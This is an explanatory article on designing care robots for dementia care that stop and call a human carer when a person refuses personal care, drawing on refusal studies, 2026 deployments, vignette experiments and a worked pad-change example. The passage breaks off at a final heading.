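# Care robots that stop when a person refuses care and call a human carer

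## What is a contested care task, and what can care robots do today?

A care robot is a machine that helps an older, ill or disabled person with daily life. Some care robots only talk or carry things. Others touch or move the body to provide personal care, which is help with washing, dressing, toileting, eating and moving. People who depend on this help need it many times a day, but sometimes they do not want it. They may turn to the wall when the flannel comes out, or clamp their mouth shut when offered a spoon. A refusal is any sign that a person does not want the care now, whether in words, by gesture or by pushing away. A scheduled care task becomes contested when the person refuses it.

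When a person refuses care, a robot can carry on, leave the task undone, or stop and call a human, who decides what happens next. Carrying on by holding, pressing or overpowering the person is forced care. A robot built to stop and call has a pause-and-escalate design. The responder is the carer, nurse, relative or remote operator who receives the call. The handover is the moment when the task and the decision about it pass from the robot to the human.

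Giving up is probably the gentle choice when a person refuses a hair wash, but respecting a refusal of other care can harm them. *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2022) mentions urine burns among the results of incomplete care. A later review, *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025), adds damaged skin and, later, sedating medication, restraint and admission to hospital or a care home.

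Robots that give intimate care are still rare, so most knowledge about contested tasks comes from studies of human carers, interviews, imagined scenarios and laboratory prototypes.

### How common refusals are, and what goes with them

The best figures on refusal of care come from a 2022 study by Backhouse and colleagues, who recruited 130 pairs in England between January 2019 and May 2021. Each pair was a person aged 65 or over with advanced dementia and the carer who regularly helped them with tasks such as washing and dressing. The carer was a relative in 106 pairs and a care-home staff member in 24. Carers reported which of 13 refusal behaviours, such as saying no, clamping the jaw or pushing the carer away, had occurred in the past month.

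Of the 129 carers who answered, 88 (68%) reported at least one of these behaviours, and those 88 reported more than four different ones on average. The 2025 review also describes refusals as common in moderate and advanced dementia.

The researchers had expected care-home staff to meet fewer refusals than relatives, and trained carers fewer than untrained ones, but they found neither. Their statistical model compared how many kinds of refusal each carer saw. It put the difference between care-home and family pairs at 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.44 fewer to 1.75 more, and the difference for training was just as close to zero. They conclude that refusals are about as prevalent whoever gives the care, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The model didn't test whether the person refused at all, and in the raw counts, 22 of 24 care-home pairs reported refusals, against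 66 of 105 family pairs. With only 24 pairs from eight homes, the study could also easily have missed a difference. It does show that people still refused care from professionals and from relatives who had known them for decades, so there is little reason to expect that a well-engineered robot would avoid refusals.

More dependent and more agitated residents refused care in more ways. The study scored independence in daily activities from 0 to 54 and agitation from 29 to 203. Ten points less independence went with roughly one more kind of refusal, and so did ten points more agitation. The link with dependence makes sense, since someone who needs more help goes through more care episodes and has more occasions to object. The link with agitation is harder to interpret, because the agitation scale itself counts pushing and screaming, and a carer may have reported the same shove on both forms.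 Backhouse and colleagues regard refusal and agitation as separate things with separate causes, and they did not claim that dependence or agitation produces refusals. Still, the pattern is a problem for using robots to relieve staff, because the residents who need the most lifting, washing and changing are also the most likely to refuse help.

The study has two gaps that matter for robot design. It did not measure pain or delirium, either of which could cause a refusal. It also counted kinds of behaviour over a month, so we can't use its figures to calculate what share of pad changes would end in a refusal.

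People refuse care for many reasons. According to the 2025 review, which draws on 71 sources and 15 interviews, the person may not recognise the carer or understand what the carer is trying to do, or may be hungry, thirsty or in pain. The carer may also act too quickly or fail to listen. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 32 carers for *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (2022). They note that carers sometimes cause refusals without meaning to, and that knowing the person was central to how carers coped. Most of the evidence comes from institutions. Of the review's 71 sources, 44 come from care homes or nursing homes, seven from families and three from home-care services. Only five of the 71 deal specifically with continence care.

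Refusals are also often silent. The observers in *Nurturing Attentiveness*, a study of personal care in advanced dementia, used a validated scale with a different list of 13 behaviours. Four involve the voice: saying no, crying, threatening, and screaming or yelling. The other nine are movements, such as turning away, pulling away, grabbing the carer, hitting, and pressing the limbs against the body. A robot that listened only for the word "no" would miss most of these behaviours. Continuing care because the robot did not notice a refusal is a missed refusal, and the person receiving care cannot tell it from force.

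### What care robots did in 2026

Most robots in care homes in 2026 did not touch anyone. Sonntagsblatt reported that a three-year German project at a Caritas home in Garmisch-Partenkirchen found robots most useful for fetching and carrying, laying out materials, documentation and reordering. This evidence is limited because the account comes from Caritas, the charity that runs the home, and the team tested its scenarios in a simulation-based setting inside the building, not on ordinary shifts. But the finding fits how homes elsewhere were using robots. In a nursing home in Shenzhen, according to Global Times, a wheeled humanoid delivered supplies, folded clothes and tidied tables, while other robots played chess with residents or led tai chi.

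The typical robot in private homes gives reminders. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes Stretch, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed with a couple in Durham, New Hampshire. It prompts the husband, who has dementia, to eat lunch and drink water, and asks him to answer yes or no when it is time to exercise. If he answers no, he misses a workout. A refusal has minor consequences when the robot has only asked a question, and much of the difficulty with contested tasks starts when the robot is physically handling the person.

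Machines that do touch people tend to do one job, with staff close by. At an eldercare centre in Beijing that opened in March 2026, the busiest machines gave massages. A therapist there told The Straits Times (*‘You don’t feel so alone’*) that one person can run three or four at once. The clients come by choice and can presumably get up and leave. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a September showcase in Seoul that came closer to intimate care, with a capsule-style shower chair, a portable feeding unit and a device that processes excretion automatically.

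A toileting robot can still leave much of the work to a human carer. *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场* (Han 韩中美, 2026) describes an example from Hangzhou, a machine that went on sale on 24 November 2026 and spares its user the walk to the bathroom at night. One of the first users is a woman in her nineties. Her daughter no longer has to walk her to the toilet, but still gets up, helps her out of bed and seats her on the machine. The manufacturer says the machine saves nearly 138 minutes of care time a day for a person who needs help with toileting around the clock. No independent group has checked this figure.

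Some Chinese firms promise far more. *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) lists a Shenzhen company's humanoids, designed to help with toileting, bathing, feeding, transfers and dressing, and reports that similar products are on trial in care homes and community centres. The article credits them with reducing the lifting carers do. None of these accounts describes a robot on the market that washes, changes or dresses a person with no human present. Such a product could exist unnoticed, though a company that had one would have good reason to advertise it.

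The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two surveys that Kim Young-sun of Kyung Hee University presented at a forum in October. In one, 115 nursing-home workers rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, and most wanted robots for that work. In the other, 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community most wanted help with safety, for instance in the bathroom, and 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body. Both samples are small, but the work that staff most wanted robots to do involves the touch that worried nearly a third of the older group.

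### The lifting robot and the simulated bath

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot called AIREC lifting a medical manikin from a hospital bed, turning, and setting it down in a wheelchair without human intervention. The team, from Edinburgh, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi, believes this is the first such transfer by a humanoid. From 2006 to 2015, Japanese robots had already moved real people between bed and chair, but a carer did parts of the job, such as lifting the legs.

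The manikin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg. The researchers trained the control program by trial and error in simulation, then replayed the recorded movements on the real robot, so the arms followed a fixed path whatever the manikin did. They wrapped its wrists and knees loosely together to make the task easier. Some replays failed. Holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated for 220. There is no guarantee that the program will keep the robot's movements safe if the situation changes slightly, and the researchers call whole-body touch sensing imperative for later versions. AIREC's emergency stops tripped often while it lowered the manikin into the chair. They respond to the robot's balance, joint positions and motor loads, but none of the stops in the paper responds to an objection from the person.

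One of the simulated experiments bears directly on refusal, although Miller and colleagues do not discuss it in those terms. To train the robot to cope with a patient's spasms or tremors, they struck the simulated person's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 newtons. The program learned to hold tighter by wrapping one hand over the person's shoulder, moving the other closer to the chest and drawing the body in towards its own. This is the right response if someone has a spasm while being lifted, because they could otherwise fall. But a spasm and a shove that means "let go of me" can look much the same to a robot that registers only the movement, and tightening its grip on someone who wants to be let go is forced care. The physical robot never ran this behaviour live. A care robot that did would need some way of telling a spasm from a refusal before it lifted anyone.

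Washing is no further along. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested robot programs on a simulated bathing task that involved touching, pushing and scrubbing the forearm, upper arm and abdomen of a soft-bodied virtual patient. The best method, which chose among scripted movements, completed 102 of 140 trials (72.9%). It completed 79 (56.4%) when the researchers also required it to touch the right part of the body and stay under a force limit, set at about a third of published pain thresholds. A general-purpose robot model, used without any training for care, completed one of 140 trials and failed the safety check on that one. The virtual patient's limbs give way when pushed but never push back, so these results only cover washing someone who does not resist.

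Progress may be quick. Ifeng reports that the Japanese programme behind AIREC aims to have a robot change a nappy by 2030. The example that follows uses this task.

### Anna's case

Anna, a hypothetical 84-year-old with advanced dementia, lives in a care home with 50 beds and one carer on duty at night. At 3 a.m. a robot comes to her bed to change her wet continence pad. She pushes its arm away and shouts.

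Anna's robot is hypothetical too, since no robot described above can do its job. Her refusal is ordinary, as pushing away and yelling are both on the scale that the observers in *Nurturing Attentiveness* used. A bystander could not tell from either behaviour what is wrong. Anna may be in pain, cold, or frightened by a shape beside the bed that she does not recognise, or she may simply want to sleep. If the robot carries on, it has to overpower a frail woman in the dark. If it gives up, she lies in a wet pad, possibly until morning, which could damage her skin. If it stops and calls, the only carer who can come has 49 other residents and may be busy with one of them.

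In the second version, Anna lives alone and her daughter is 40 minutes away. The wet pad and the push are the same as in the first version, but there is no carer in the building. The daughter may not answer the robot's call, and even if she wakes, answers and sets out at once, Anna waits 40 minutes with the robot beside her bed.

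## Why leave the decision to a human?

Anna's push and shout are enough to make the robot stop, but what should happen next depends on why she is refusing. If her hip hurts when anyone turns her, she needs pain relief and a gentler way of changing the pad. If the robot's hand is cold, a warm cloth may be enough. If she only wants to sleep, the pad can perhaps wait an hour. A human carer can find out which of these is true and change the care to suit, whereas a robot that has registered only a push can either carry on or go away.

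### What a human can find out

People also refuse care for reasons other than misunderstanding, pain or rushed care. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, adds that "no" may be the easiest answer, or a reaction to a carer who pushes too hard or talks to an adult as if to a small child. Other refusals rest on reasons that anyone might have, such as a sense of privacy. So a "no" can be a misunderstanding or a fairly competent decision, and the two can sound the same.

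Nordgren also distinguishes care from the device that helps deliver it. People eventually need food, washing and medicine, but a technical aid is usually optional, so he wants carers to put less pressure on people to accept the device than to accept the care. Anna may be refusing the robot rather than the clean pad. The quickest way to find out is for a person to offer to change her pad by hand, and the robot can't do that alone.

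It helps if the person who comes knows Anna. The carers whom Backhouse and colleagues interviewed called knowing the person central to how they coped, and *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) makes the point philosophically. On a relational view of autonomy, people form and hold on to their decisions through their ties to others. When someone with dementia can no longer express a wish, relatives and friends can often work it out from the values and dislikes they have known for years. Kropf also requires them to be able to justify what they decide. A carer can explain in the morning why she did or didn't leave Anna in a wet pad, and Anna's daughter can argue with her about it. But Kropf is thinking mainly of relatives and other trusted people who speak for someone in a hospital or care home, so his argument is much weaker for an agency carer who has only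 recently met Anna.

A carer who has learned the reason for a refusal also has more ways to respond. Nordgren lists eight responses to a "no" other than accepting it. The mildest are fitting the information to the person, rephrasing the question and giving reasons. Next are nudging (presenting the same choice more invitingly), promising a treat afterwards and appealing to the doctor's authority. The harshest are deception, such as hiding crushed pills in food, and coercion. His default is to accept the refusal, because a shower can often wait a day or two. He considers pressure defensible only when further waiting would endanger survival, health or hygiene. Even then, he wants carers and close family to agree that stepping in serves the person's interest, and to agree on the method. He thinks rules can guide these judgements but, following the ethicist Søren Holm, that no set of rules can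 replace them.

A robot could do some of those eight steps, such as rephrasing its question or coming back in 20 minutes. The argument for a human therefore rests on the harder ones, which are working out why the person is refusing and changing the care in a way that nobody programmed in advance.

### A "no" that someone else can overrule

Suppose Anna pushes the robot's arm away only because she does not want anyone to change her. The robot stops, but ten minutes later a carer arrives, holds her wrists and changes her anyway. Her refusal has only delayed the change. Calling somebody who may override a "no" treats it as provisional. A simpler robot that accepted every refusal as final would never lead to forced care by this route. It might also respect Anna's refusals more reliably than people do, because it does not have 49 other residents to see to or a shift to finish.

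In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at one nursing home about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy and walk there with them. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, and that this choice matters more than the benefit of the therapy. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." But every group except the residents wanted the robot to urge the person to go before accepting a refusal. Therapists in particular wanted to be told about refusals so that they could step in.

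Zhong and Schmiedel present that notice to staff as a compromise that keeps care going without fully overriding the resident. It suits the staff, who wanted the notices, but the researchers warn that residents may feel watched if a robot reports on their condition without their consent. A call about a refusal is arguably such a report. Still, only five residents took part, and missing a therapy session is much less serious than lying in a wet pad. The carers' respect for a resident's choice also had a limit. On whether residents could walk back to their rooms alone, one carer said that some cannot judge the danger and that safety then comes first.

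The main reply to the objection is that a robot that accepts every refusal can leave the person suffering. If Anna pushed because her hip hurt, withdrawing respects no wish of hers, since she never had a view about the pad. She stays wet and in pain, and the robot logs a correctly handled refusal. Unlike the harm from a missed therapy session, this harm grows by the hour. A refusal that nobody hears about also can't lead to any change, so if the trouble is a cold hand, the robot will return with the same cold hand tomorrow night.

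This reply justifies calling a carer to find out what is wrong, but not to give the care despite the refusal. The same robot and alarm could serve either purpose. Which one they serve depends on what the home expects of its carers, and in particular on whether it accepts a night note such as "she didn't want it, so I left her and looked in again at four".

When people can decide for themselves, their refusal is final. A man with a broken hip and a clear mind who tells the robot not to wash him has capacity, which in law means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A carer who comes may offer him something else or check that he is all right, but whether to wash him is not her decision. Anna's case is different because she may no longer be able to weigh a night's sleep against damage to her skin, but her objection still counts.

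Designers can also have a robot call a human about some refusals but not others. The medication robot that Michael and Susan Anderson programmed, for example, alerts a human only when a refusal could do enough harm.

### Force from a human and force from a robot

One reason to leave the decision to a human is that people seem to object less to force from a human than from a machine. The evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short story and judge a character's conduct. Researchers randomly assign each person one version of the story, so differences in the ratings beyond chance must come from differences between the versions.

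In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked participants to judge a nurse in a story set in a hospital in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician insists on it, but the nurse knows that the patient does not absolutely need it. The nurse, who is a human in some versions and a robot in others, either forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the physician and leaves the patient alone. Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, for instance that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, where higher means more approval.

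They ran this design four times, twice in Finnish public libraries and twice online, adding a new variation each time after the first. Their abstract gives 2,150 participants, but the samples they analysed add up to 1,883.

| Setting | People analysed | What else the story varied | How far the robot scored below the human when the nurse used force | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
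| Library, Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Online | 981 | Nurse competent or incompetent | 0.58 (competent), 0.68 (incompetent) | 0.02 |
| Library, Helsinki | 267 | Patient alive or dead the next day | 0.56 (alive), 0.70 (dead) | 0.03 |
| Online | 500 | Supervising doctor human or AI | about 0.72 | 0.06 |

The last gap in the table is half the published figure of 1.44, which seems, from the test statistic printed beside it, to be the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor. The effect size in the final column measures how strongly the difference between human and robot depended on what the nurse did, as a share of the variation in scores left after setting the other factors aside. These shares are modest, at 2% to 6%, but the pattern appeared every time. Readers rated the robot half a point to a full point lower than the human when the nurse used force, and mostly rated the two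 alike when the nurse respected the refusal.

In the same four experiments, readers also generally preferred the nurse who left the patient alone. It is hard to say how far this reflects respect for the patient, because leaving the patient alone always meant disobeying the physician. Readers may have just liked a nurse who could question an order, a possibility that Laakasuo and colleagues also consider. The story also favours leaving the patient alone, because the patient could do without the medicine. Leaving Anna's pad as it is will harm her, so readers might accept more pressure in her case.

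The experiment on competence found an exception. When the story described the human nurse as competent, readers preferred her to respect the refusal. When it described her as careless and error-prone, they slightly preferred her to obey the doctor and use force, by 0.35 points. A follow-up with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, found a similar reversal for a nurse whom her colleagues disliked. Readers seem to have trusted a good nurse to defy the doctor but wanted a poor one to follow orders. So public approval of a carer who honours Anna's refusal may depend partly on the carer's reputation, even though that has nothing to do with Anna's refusal.

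A later online experiment adapted the story for 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, and removed the physical force. The nurse, again human or robot, visits a woman of sound mind at home who refuses her medicine because she finds it unpleasant. The nurse explains why she should take it, then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take it. Readers approved more when the nurse respected her decision (5.16 out of 7, against 4.54 for insisting; partial η² 0.08). For both decisions, their approval did not detectably differ between the human and the robot, but they held the human more responsible (4.44 against 3.30). They also found the nurse who respected her decision much warmer than the one who insisted (4.88 against 3.39), though slightly less competent and less trustworthy.

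Together, the experiments suggest that people find it somewhat more acceptable for a human than for a robot to use force, but no more acceptable for a human to insist in words. This is a guess, since the second story differed in several other ways. The patient was at home and was not in compulsory treatment, and the human nurse, like the robot, followed instructions from an AI system. The participants were also recruited through social networks and acquaintances, and many were students or health workers.

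### Why the same finding is a warning

The tolerance for human force does support having the robot stop and call a human carer. Some contested tasks will end with somebody holding a frail person's arm, and there are reasons to want a human to do it. Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish residential homes about the version in which a robot forces the medicine on the patient. Many of them said that a human nurse could at least explain herself or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. The robot seemed to them cold and impossible to negotiate with. These reasons are sensible, and they concern what a person can do for the patient, not how the scene looks to a bystander.

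But some residents thought force from a human would be worse, because a human would know exactly what she was doing. Many were so focused on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the story involved a robot. That reaction is the first sign of a problem with the design, because it suggests that force may feel much the same to the patient whoever uses it.

The readers who showed the extra half a point of tolerance were onlookers, and their tolerance doesn't help the person whose wrists someone is holding. If a care home's robots passed every contested task to carers, who then used force each time, the number of forced changes would stay the same while public disapproval fell. The home would probably also face less pressure to find out why its residents refuse.

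It may also not be enough for a human to make the decision. In the first three experiments, a human physician had ordered the medicine, and readers still marked the robot down for carrying out the order. In the fourth, the gap between robot and human was about the same whether the order came from a human doctor or an AI. A remote operator who watches Anna through a camera and presses "continue" would put her robot in nearly the same position, although the robot in the story also works out for itself that obeying is better. The residents valued a human who could talk to the patient, and Anna would not be able to talk with an operator who only presses a button.

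### Owners, and carers who want the robot to say "no"

Who the human decision-maker works for seems to matter too. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on the ethics of robots. The poll drew 325 responses to two invented cases, in which a woman with a drinking problem tells her care robot to fetch alcohol and a severely obese man who has had a stroke tells his to bring junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, however, respondents split evenly.

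The poll bears on Anna's case only indirectly, because its patients demand something harmful and she is refusing something useful. But it suggests that people take a patient's word less seriously when someone else owns the machine. The home owns Anna's robot, and the decision passes to the home once a carer arrives, but that is a poor reason to give her "no" less weight. One respondent proposed that the robot should object once or twice and then obey. Pause-and-escalate reverses that order, with the robot obeying at once and a human possibly objecting later.

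Robohub's *Survey* (2016) used a scenario closer to Anna's. Two researchers, Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, asked readers what a home robot may do when an elderly woman refuses her medicine. According to Laakasuo and colleagues' summary of the pair's 2020 article, people generally rejected a care robot violating a patient's autonomy, but their ratings varied with how serious the illness was and with what the robot did, from repeating the request to giving the medicine by force.

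Family carers sometimes want a robot to handle a disagreement rather than hand it over to them. *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, by Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, describes design workshops with 13 people, aged 62 to 85, who were caring for a husband, wife or parent with dementia. The situations offered as starting points included getting the person to bathe. Several participants wanted the robot to say the things they hated saying, a role the researchers call the "bad guy". Kenneth's wife, who also had cancer and diabetes, wanted more than ten popsicles a day. He imagined a robot that would bring a few and then firmly announce the last one, so that he could mildly agree and avoid an argument. Sandra wanted a pill dispenser that spoke in the voice of her relative's doctor.

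These carers had noticed a harm that people arguing for a human decision tend to leave out. Each time a relative has to overrule a refusal, it does some damage to the relationship between two people who may have been married for 50 years. If a robot calls Anna's daughter whenever Anna objects, the daughter has to enforce the care night after night, and Anna may come to dread her visits.

But the carers' wish doesn't show that the robot should be the one to overrule a refusal. Kenneth's robot withholds a popsicle, which it can do without touching anyone. A robot that made his wife swallow a pill would do what readers of the nursing stories condemned most. The people with dementia did not design these robots, either. Moharana and colleagues also worry that a machine with a doctor's voice may deceive someone who cannot tell the difference, and that a robot that takes over the hard conversations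 may also take away human company.

### Testing both arguments on Anna

In the care home, a carer's decision may serve Anna better than automatically accepting her refusal, depending on why she pushed and what the carer does on arrival.

If Anna refused because the robot's hand was cold, automatic acceptance would leave her wet until morning. A carer who warms the cloth, says Anna's name and offers to do the change herself may have her dry and asleep within minutes, without overruling her. A carer also does better if Anna refused because of pain, since the carer can see her guarding her hip, give up on the change for now and fetch a nurse.

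If Anna only wants to sleep, the robot that accepts every refusal does the right thing immediately by leaving her alone. The carer does the same only if she is willing to leave Anna in a wet pad, knowing that Anna's skin is at risk and that the day shift may ask questions. If she has six minutes and another alarm is ringing, she may hold Anna's wrists and change her, whatever the reason for the push. Anna would then have been better off with the robot, at least on a night when an hour or two in the pad would have done her little harm. The argument for a human decision therefore holds only if the carer has time to look for the reason and permission to leave the task undone.

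When Anna is at home, the person who knows her best is her daughter, who is 40 minutes away. If the daughter answers the robot's call, she might recognise the shout as the one that follows a bad dream, and her voice through the robot's speaker may calm her mother enough for the change to go ahead. If talking fails, however, she can only tell the robot to leave Anna alone or to carry on, and carrying on would mean using force on the instruction of someone who is not in the room. The robot should still call the daughter, because of what she knows and what she can say to Anna, but it should not offer her the option of telling it to continue against her mother's refusal.

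## How does a robot pause and call a carer?

A robot that only gives reminders can leave when a person says no, but one that is changing Anna's pad has to take its hands off her without leaving her half turned or uncovered, and then reach somebody who can come. The table below divides this process into states. In each state, the robot does one thing until an event moves it to another. No published design for personal care appears to include every step, so the sequence combines parts of several.

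| State | What the robot does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Changes the pad, announces each step, watches for a refusal | A refusal → Stopping. The clean pad is on → Closed |
| Stopping | Stops pressing, eases Anna onto her back, covers her, withdraws its arms | Anna lies safely and nothing holds her → Calling |
| Calling | Tells Anna that it has stopped, sends a message | A responder accepts → Waiting. Timeout → Fallback |
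| Waiting | Keeps its hands off her, watches for a fall | The responder reaches the bed → Handed over. Nobody arrives in time → Fallback |
| Handed over | Does only what the responder asks | The responder changes the pad by hand or leaves it → Closed. The responder restarts the robot and Anna agrees → Working |
| Fallback | Follows a plan that the home or family chose beforehand | A responder answers → Waiting |
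| Closed | Completes the log | The next scheduled task → Working |

Once this robot has stopped, only a responder at the bedside can restart it. Some real designs let the robot restart by itself.

### Noticing the refusal

Anna pushes and shouts, so her robot has two strong signals, but many refusals are less obvious. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to care for people with dementia, scores ten kinds of behaviour for resistance, from 0 to 3. Pushing the caregiver away, throwing things and slapping the table each score 3, and shaking the head scores 2. Stepping back, freezing mid-step, hesitant speech and several seconds of silence each score 1. Nodding and holding the caregiver's hand each score 0.

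A ranking like this helps an agent judge whether a conversation is going better or worse, but it is a poor guide to when a robot should stop touching someone, because a person who pulls away has refused as clearly as one who hits. Any clear movement away should therefore stop the robot, whatever its score, and the robot can include the score in its message to the carer to show how upset the person is. A robot should not stop at every silence, because someone with advanced dementia may say nothing for hours and the robot would never finish a task. The next section, on call thresholds, covers when a robot should respond to silence.

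In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use the term "reluctant consent" for responses between a clear "no" and agreement. They draw on legal ideas of consent to work out how robots should behave around people. In their example, a taxi driver takes a route through a part of town where the passenger once experienced trauma. The passenger says nothing but may look away from the window or close her eyes. Sarathy and colleagues think the driver should notice this and consider another route. The equivalent for a robot would be to slow down and ask again before the next touch.

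The robot also needs a way to receive these signals. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pepper humanoid that guides people with dementia through taking their pills and records speech only after the user presses a button on its tablet. This avoids an always-on microphone, which seems reasonable when the task is finding a pill bottle. But Anna, lying on her back in the dark, will not press a button to object. A robot that touches her has to listen the whole time, and it also needs a camera to see her turn her head, so noticing her refusal requires a live recording device at the most private moment of her day.

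Force sensors in the arm avoid some of that intrusion, but they detect only refusals that involve contact. Telling a spasm from a shove is difficult, which mostly doesn't matter while Anna is lying flat, because stopping is a safe response to both, but does matter once the robot is carrying her.

### Getting its hands off her

If a robot's arm stops across a person's hip, it is still holding them down. In *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a bed-bathing robot that receives a complaint first retracts to a preset position. That would be enough if the person were flat on their back with the blanket on. If they are on their side with their incontinence pad open, the robot's hand may be keeping them from rolling.

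Each phase of the task needs its own safe stopping point. Before the blanket comes off, the robot can simply withdraw. If the pad is open, it should cover her, first easing her back if it has turned her. In the middle of a lift, it has to lower her to the nearest safe surface, which means holding her for several more seconds after she has asked it to let go.

Presumed consent could justify those seconds. Sarathy and colleagues take their categories from the law on intentional harm to other people, where presumed consent covers contact that a person did not agree to but would have accepted if asked. One of their examples is a bystander who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of the path of a car. This reasoning fits easing Anna onto her back fairly well, but it does not cover finishing the pad change, because she has already refused that.

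### What it says to Anna

In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) studied seven caregivers at one senior living facility in the American Midwest. They observed the caregivers in eight sessions and interviewed five of them. The caregivers asked before they did things to residents and said what they were doing. One told a resident, "I'm gonna straighten you out, okay?" Stegner and Mutlu propose that a care robot should also ask permission and then describe its actions as it goes.

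The caregivers in their account also asked permission for tasks the resident could not opt out of. Between people who know each other, the question is still a courtesy. But if a robot asks "May I change your pad?" and changes it regardless, the question is meaningless, and a person who has learned this will have little reason to answer in words next time. A robot that pauses and calls a carer should therefore ask only when it will act on the answer.

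After stopping, the robot probably needs to say only a few short sentences, such as "I've stopped. I won't touch you. I'm calling someone to help." It should name a carer only after that carer has accepted the call, because otherwise Anna may wait for someone who isn't coming. It should tell Anna about the call because the call passes on information about her.

More talk from the robot could easily turn into pressure. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), an interview study, notes that people with dementia can find correction by another human confrontational, and one participant thought "the robot should know if the person likes being told or asked". The Pepper robot, by contrast, offers to repeat or rephrase an instruction when a user doesn't respond in time, and Gangaraju and colleagues wrote its prompts for reluctant users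 to keep them motivated to complete the task. That suits a pill reminder, which the user can walk away from, but a robot that keeps coaxing after someone in bed has pushed it has not really stopped.

If the person has capacity, the robot can also ask whether he wants it to call anyone. The man with the broken hip who refuses a wash may prefer that it just note his refusal.

### The call and the wait

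Stegner and Mutlu include a scene close to Anna's. A robot arrives to help a resident, finds her upset and alerts a caregiver, who comforts her while the robot gets on with other tasks. In another of their examples, a robot brings a snack to a resident, who is confused by the robot and feels unsafe. They want the robot to tell a caregiver that the resident needs a human, rather than leave the snack and go. This division of labour follows what caregivers told them. One said that a robot would have to help a resident calm down before doing anything else, but several doubted that a robot could give comfort, and one pointed out that it "doesn't have a beating heart".

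These are proposals from a small study. None of the caregivers had encountered a robot outside entertainment and other media, the researchers interviewed no residents, and the study did not involve a robot. The scene also doesn't cover what happens in the minutes between the alert and the caregiver's arrival. The robot can't leave Anna for another task during that time, because she may try to climb out of bed.

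The caregivers disagreed more about who should be in charge of the robot than about whether it should call. All but one wanted some hierarchy of authority. One suggested that a nurse manager should set the robot's priorities and that caregivers on the shift should be able to change them. The order in which the robot calls people has to be settled before the night begins. Zhong and Schmiedel found that nursing-home residents wanted a say in how far a robot takes part in their care, so it seems obvious to ask them whom it should call. A doctor can also leave instructions. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan and Michael Anderson imagine a doctor who has told a care robot to contact her if her patient starts drinking heavily, because that might be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. When the patient asks for another glass, the robot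 contacts her and does not pour it.

The message should let the carer decide how fast to come and what to bring. For Anna it might read: "Room 12, Anna. Pad change stopped at 3:02. She pushed my arm away and shouted when I turned her onto her left side. She is on her back, under her blanket. The pad is wet. Nobody is touching her." This describes what she did and when. "Anna is aggressive" would be shorter, but it would leave out the clue about her left side and put the carer on guard against her.

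A good message might also include what usually helps, such as leaving the bathroom light on, but somebody would have to write that down first. One caregiver whom Stegner and Mutlu interviewed said that the medical record does not list which blankets residents like or the order in which they like them. Each caregiver learns these things by working with the person.

Some simple robots already send notifications. According to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026), ElliQ, a companion for older people that looks like a desk lamp, can notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell. ElliQ doesn't touch anyone, so if nobody answers, the user is in the same situation as before. Anna's robot, however, would have stopped halfway through a task that somebody still has to finish or decide to leave.

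### Restarting, and keeping a record

When a carer at the far end of the building presses "accept", they take on the decision about the pad, but only the robot is in the room to detect Anna getting up, so it should keep monitoring her until the carer reaches the bed. The carer can restart the robot only after arriving, and it should then begin again from the first question, with Anna free to refuse again.

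Stegner and Mutlu also suggest that a caregiver who settles a conflict could tell the robot how to handle similar ones in future, so that over time it would need to ask less often. In their example, a diabetic resident asks for candy, and the robot tells him that it has to check with the caregiver. Learning from the caregiver's answer is sensible in that case but risky for refusals, because the robot could treat a tired carer's "carry on, she always does that" as a standing rule. Stegner and Mutlu do separate safety tasks, which might stay fixed, from preferences, which should adapt. By the same logic, the robot could learn to warm the cloth or come an hour later, but no instruction should make it slower to stop.

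They also want the robot to keep a log of its tasks and anything it has learned, which caregivers can read. For a contested task, the log should record what the sensors registered, what the robot said, when it called, when somebody accepted the call and arrived, who decided, and whether the carer changed the pad, left it or restarted the robot. The caregivers in assisted living usually wrote their notes at the end of the shift, hours after some of the events. The robot's times would be more exact, but its record of the carer's reasons would still depend on what she chose to enter.

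### Anna's night, state by state

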